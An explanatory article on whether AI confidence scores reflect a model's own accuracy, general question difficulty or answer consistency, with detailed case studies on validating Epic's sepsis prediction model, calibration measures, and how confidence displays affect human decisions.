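A model's confidence may reflect its chance of being right, how hard the question is for models in general, or how consistently the model gives the same answer. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty relative to a population of answerers, and confidence as specific to one model and its response. Two invented questions separate these three possibilities, which many questions don't.

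| | This model is right | Other models are right | This model repeats its usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Question B | 5% | 90% | 95% |

If confidence tracks the model's own accuracy, it is high for A and low for B. If it tracks general difficulty, the order is reversed. If it tracks consistency, it is high for both, even though the model nearly always gets B wrong.

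Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On held-out topics, predicted and true accuracy had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the numbers the untrained models stated. Part of this difference may come from reading the prediction from the model's internal state instead of its text.

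Whether the predictions tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5 9B on new medical topics, the predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and the model gave high predictions for many questions it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions likewise shifted from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data. A benchmark that resembles a model's confidence training can therefore make its predictions look much better at tracking accuracy than they will be elsewhere.

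Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that general difficulty explained much of larger models' confidence. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer yes or no when asked if they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. On a general-knowledge test, this shared sense of difficulty correlated with shared performance at 0.59, but at only 0.23 on questions that divided the models.

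When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the first was only slightly more likely to do better, and this advantage disappeared between models of similar accuracy. The exception was mathematics, where reasoning models often worked out the answer before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, but a user who wants a reliable score has no reason to exclude it.

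They also found that the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models usually predicted one model's success better than 20 repeated judgements from that model. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for the model's own judgements. Averaging over 20 models also removes much of the noise in each model's judgements, so this result doesn't prove that those judgements contain no information specific to the model making them. The researchers asked for forecasts before the model answered, and confidence in a finished answer could be more specific to the model.

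On some tasks, stated confidence depends more on the model than on the question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess an author's age. Claude Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed close to 88%. The task is narrow, but if a benchmark pooled these answers, differences between the models could look like information about individual answers.

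Consistency between samples is still often the best confidence signal available. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), it had about twice the resolution of verbalised confidence and the best Brier score, but required ten times as much computing.

### What a benchmark should publish

Kim and Kang give a reporting checklist for comparisons of verbalised confidence with token probability. A fuller list for confidence benchmarks in general would include:

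- The confidence score and verdict for every answer, so that others can recompute the results. A benchmark with private questions can publish these without the questions.
- Accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, with the number of answers and bins, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would get by chance, and paired intervals for differences between models.
- The full prompt and sampling settings, and results for at least two other reasonable prompts. For token probabilities, this includes the text in front of the answer and the rule for combining tokens.
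- The number of unreadable replies, and whether the ranking changes if they count as wrong.
- The marking rule and both of its error rates, from a hand-checked sample of accepted and rejected answers. If the true rate is 5%, checking 400 right answers estimates it to within about two points.
- Two baselines: a constant score equal to the model's accuracy, and a score based only on how often other models get the question right. A model that can't beat the second has not shown that its confidence reflects more than general difficulty.

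## Whether good scores carry over to hospitals and human decisions

Even a carefully documented benchmark can't show how a model will perform on a particular hospital's patients. Hospitals find out through external validation, which tests a finished model on patients from a different place, period or setting than those in the development data. The best-known example involves the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score in the patient-record software of the American company Epic Systems. In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

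### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis prediction model when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a validation of it in 2021. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

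| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis prediction tool missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the stays with an alert, 12% involved sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. If they had responded to every alert to find patients who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

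Doctors had also recognised many of the 843 detected cases. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the model produced alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each patient whose treatment it might have improved.

Much of the gap between the two AUROC ranges came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after the clinician had acted. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, which improves AUROC but doesn't help the patient. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis with little clinical meaning.

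The researchers also found poor calibration, based on calibration plots (another name for reliability diagrams).

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that combines many decision trees and that hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The study compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had a higher AUROC in all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The table shows the new version's results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

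| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

All four systems had retrained the model on their own patients, yet the threshold ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using such early scores. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, and the model could not have helped them.

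The mix of patients also affects AUROC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a retrained version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home. Few of them had sepsis, and such patients are easy to rank below the sick ones. A hospital that wants help with admitted patients should therefore expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

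Dutta and colleagues also compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in research and to train the model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1, used to rate hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used in public health | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

SEP-1 gave the best discrimination and the worst calibration. A model that gave every patient a score of 0 would have an ECE equal to the sepsis rate, which is lower than the reported ECE under all three definitions, so the ECE values are worse than they look. Under SEP-1, most of the error must come from scores that were too high, because scores can fall short of the observed rate by at most 0.012 on average. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

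### One score per patient or one score per alert

A model's measured performance can depend on the unit of analysis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version in two ways on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system, without retraining it. The usual method takes one score per stay, which is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The other method tests every hour how well recent scores predict sepsis in the next eight hours.

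| | One score per stay | Repeated every hour |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Correct alerts at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per correct one | 6 | 24 |

The first method discards false alerts that a patient received long before developing sepsis. It also gives better results because patients without sepsis have short stays, which leave less time for a false alert. The second method is closer to what staff experience, since they see alerts as they occur. With a cost threshold of 10%, the same alerts are worth answering under the first method but not under the second.

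Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after one appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alert often muted a later one that would have been correct.

The low hourly AUROC may not apply everywhere. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions with an eight-hour horizon. Their model was retrained locally. They also pooled predictions from all stages of a stay, whereas Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour and averaged the results.

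### Calibration intercept and slope

ECE shows how large the average error is but not what a hospital should do about it. Two other numbers are more useful for that. They come from fitting a line that relates the model's score $p$ to the observed risk $q$, both expressed as log odds:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The calibration intercept is the value of $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1. It is 0 if the scores are right on average, positive if they are too low and negative if they are too high. The calibration slope is the value of $b$ when both $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. A slope of 1 means that the scores have the right spread. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together.

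| Score | Observed risk if the intercept is 0.81 and the slope 1 | Observed risk if the slope is 0.5 and $a$ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 75% |

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women who were not in its development data. The scores added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer. The calibration intercept was 0.81 (ideally 0) and the slope was 0.93 (ideally 1), so the scores were too low but had about the right spread.

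When a model moves to a new hospital, an intercept far from 0 with a slope near 1 suggests that the condition is more or less common there than in the model's development data. Adding a constant to the log odds corrects this, as in the prevalence adjustment described earlier. A slope well below 1 often means that the model overfitted its development data, or that its inputs are weaker predictors at the new hospital. For a yes-or-no model, correcting a slope of 0.5 is the same as applying a temperature of 2. Neither correction changes the ranking of patients, so improving a low AUROC requires better inputs or a new model.

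Both numbers describe only a straight line, so they can be perfect even if the scores are too high in the middle of the range and too low on either side. They can also be perfect when opposite errors in two groups of patients cancel out. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the calibration plot as the main tool and suggest separate plots for important groups.

### What to report about a clinical model

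Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and warned against 15 of them, including accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct. The final version of their guidance, published in 2025, contains the four recommendations given earlier, including AUROC and net benefit. They prefer a smoothed curve for the calibration plot, which avoids the arbitrary choice of bins.

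The ADNEX example shows why accuracy is on the list of measures to avoid. Recalibrating the model improved its Brier score and log loss but lowered its accuracy at the recommended 10% threshold. Accuracy fell because recalibration raised the scores, so more women without cancer crossed the threshold. Accuracy counts unnecessary surgery and a missed cancer as equally bad.

Good discrimination doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but at the 10% threshold its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no extra unnecessary operations. The gain is small because almost half the women had cancer, so operating on everyone was a reasonable policy at that threshold.

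The guidance also advises against comparing models by AUROCs from different groups of patients. It cites an older rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. By that standard, the sepsis studies are large enough overall, but some of their subgroups are too small. At Mass General Brigham's critical access hospitals, which serve rural areas, only 19 visits met the SEP-1 definition.

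### Five ways to present an AI's advice

A model can pass all these tests and still not improve decisions if people use its scores badly. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 American adults recruited online. Each participant saw details such as a person's age, education and type of work, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They made 10 practice guesses and 40 that counted toward a bonus, and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI, which combined many decision trees, was right on 80% of the cases.

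| Information from the AI | Right guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Its answer and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it more often, but overall accuracy doesn't indicate which answers to distrust. People shown the similar-case figure guessed correctly 2.5 percentage points more often than people shown only the AI's answer, a difference that could easily be chance with about 55 people per group.

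*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to doctors and says that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the cases so that the confidence score and the similar-case figure were both misleadingly high for half of the AI's mistakes. On those mistakes, the odds that people followed the AI were 2.8 times as high with the confidence score, and 1.9 times as high with the similar-case figure, as with the answer alone. For example, if people had followed the answer alone 80% of the time, they would have followed it 92% of the time with the confidence score and 88% with the similar-case figure. The similar-case figure did less harm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

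When the two figures were correctly low, both helped people reject the AI's mistakes. But across all its mistakes, these effects largely cancelled out, and most of the improvement came from people following its correct answers more often. The study is good evidence that people respond to information about individual cases and will be misled when it is wrong.

It also doesn't show that similar-case figures work better than confidence scores. The two are closely related, because a similar-case figure is the AI's observed accuracy in a group of people, much like one bin of a reliability diagram. A second model sorted people into these groups according to where the AI tended to make mistakes.

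### From lay people to doctors

All these participants were lay people, and their task made it easier to learn when to trust the AI than it would be in a hospital. They found out immediately whether each guess was right, while a doctor may never learn whether an early antibiotic prevented sepsis. Both kinds of error carried the same penalty. The AI was right four times out of five, whereas 74% to 87% of the patients flagged in the four-system sepsis study did not have sepsis. Doctors also have information that the model lacks, which could help them spot its mistakes or lead them to ignore good advice.

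A similar problem arose in a task closer to medicine. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged 15 possible cases of skin cancer, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Alone, they were right 53% of the time, while the AI was right on 12 of the 15 cases (80%). Seeing its prediction raised their accuracy on all 12 of those cases and lowered it on the other three. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) notes that people working with an AI often do no better than the AI alone, mainly because they follow its wrong advice.

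Chatbot users may never see a confidence score and have to infer one from the text. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and its internal confidence is 70%, but its readers are 85% sure, the model will score as perfectly calibrated on a benchmark even though its readers are overconfident by 15 points.

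### Testing decisions instead of scores

To predict whether confidence scores improve decisions, a benchmark would have to include the people making those decisions. It could randomly assign clinicians to assess cases without AI, with the AI's answer, or with the answer and a confidence score, and weight their errors by the harm they cause. Comparing the results with those of the AI alone would show whether the clinicians improve on it. The AI's confident mistakes should be as common in the test as in practice, because too few would make the confidence score look safer than it is.

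For a system that gives repeated alerts, the test should use the information available at each moment, before any doctor has acted, and include any muting of alerts the hospital uses. Developers should fix the threshold in advance and repeat the test at a hospital whose data were not used to choose it. Even then, better decisions on recorded cases may not lead to better health. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new sepsis model reduced deaths, and a hospital would need a trial with patients to find out.

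Such a benchmark would also need many more participants than the income study. In that study, the confidence score and the similar-case figure differed by one percentage point. With the same variation between participants, a study would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Few researchers could recruit that many doctors, so it would be more practical to have every doctor use each kind of information, on different cases. This would remove much of the variation between individuals.
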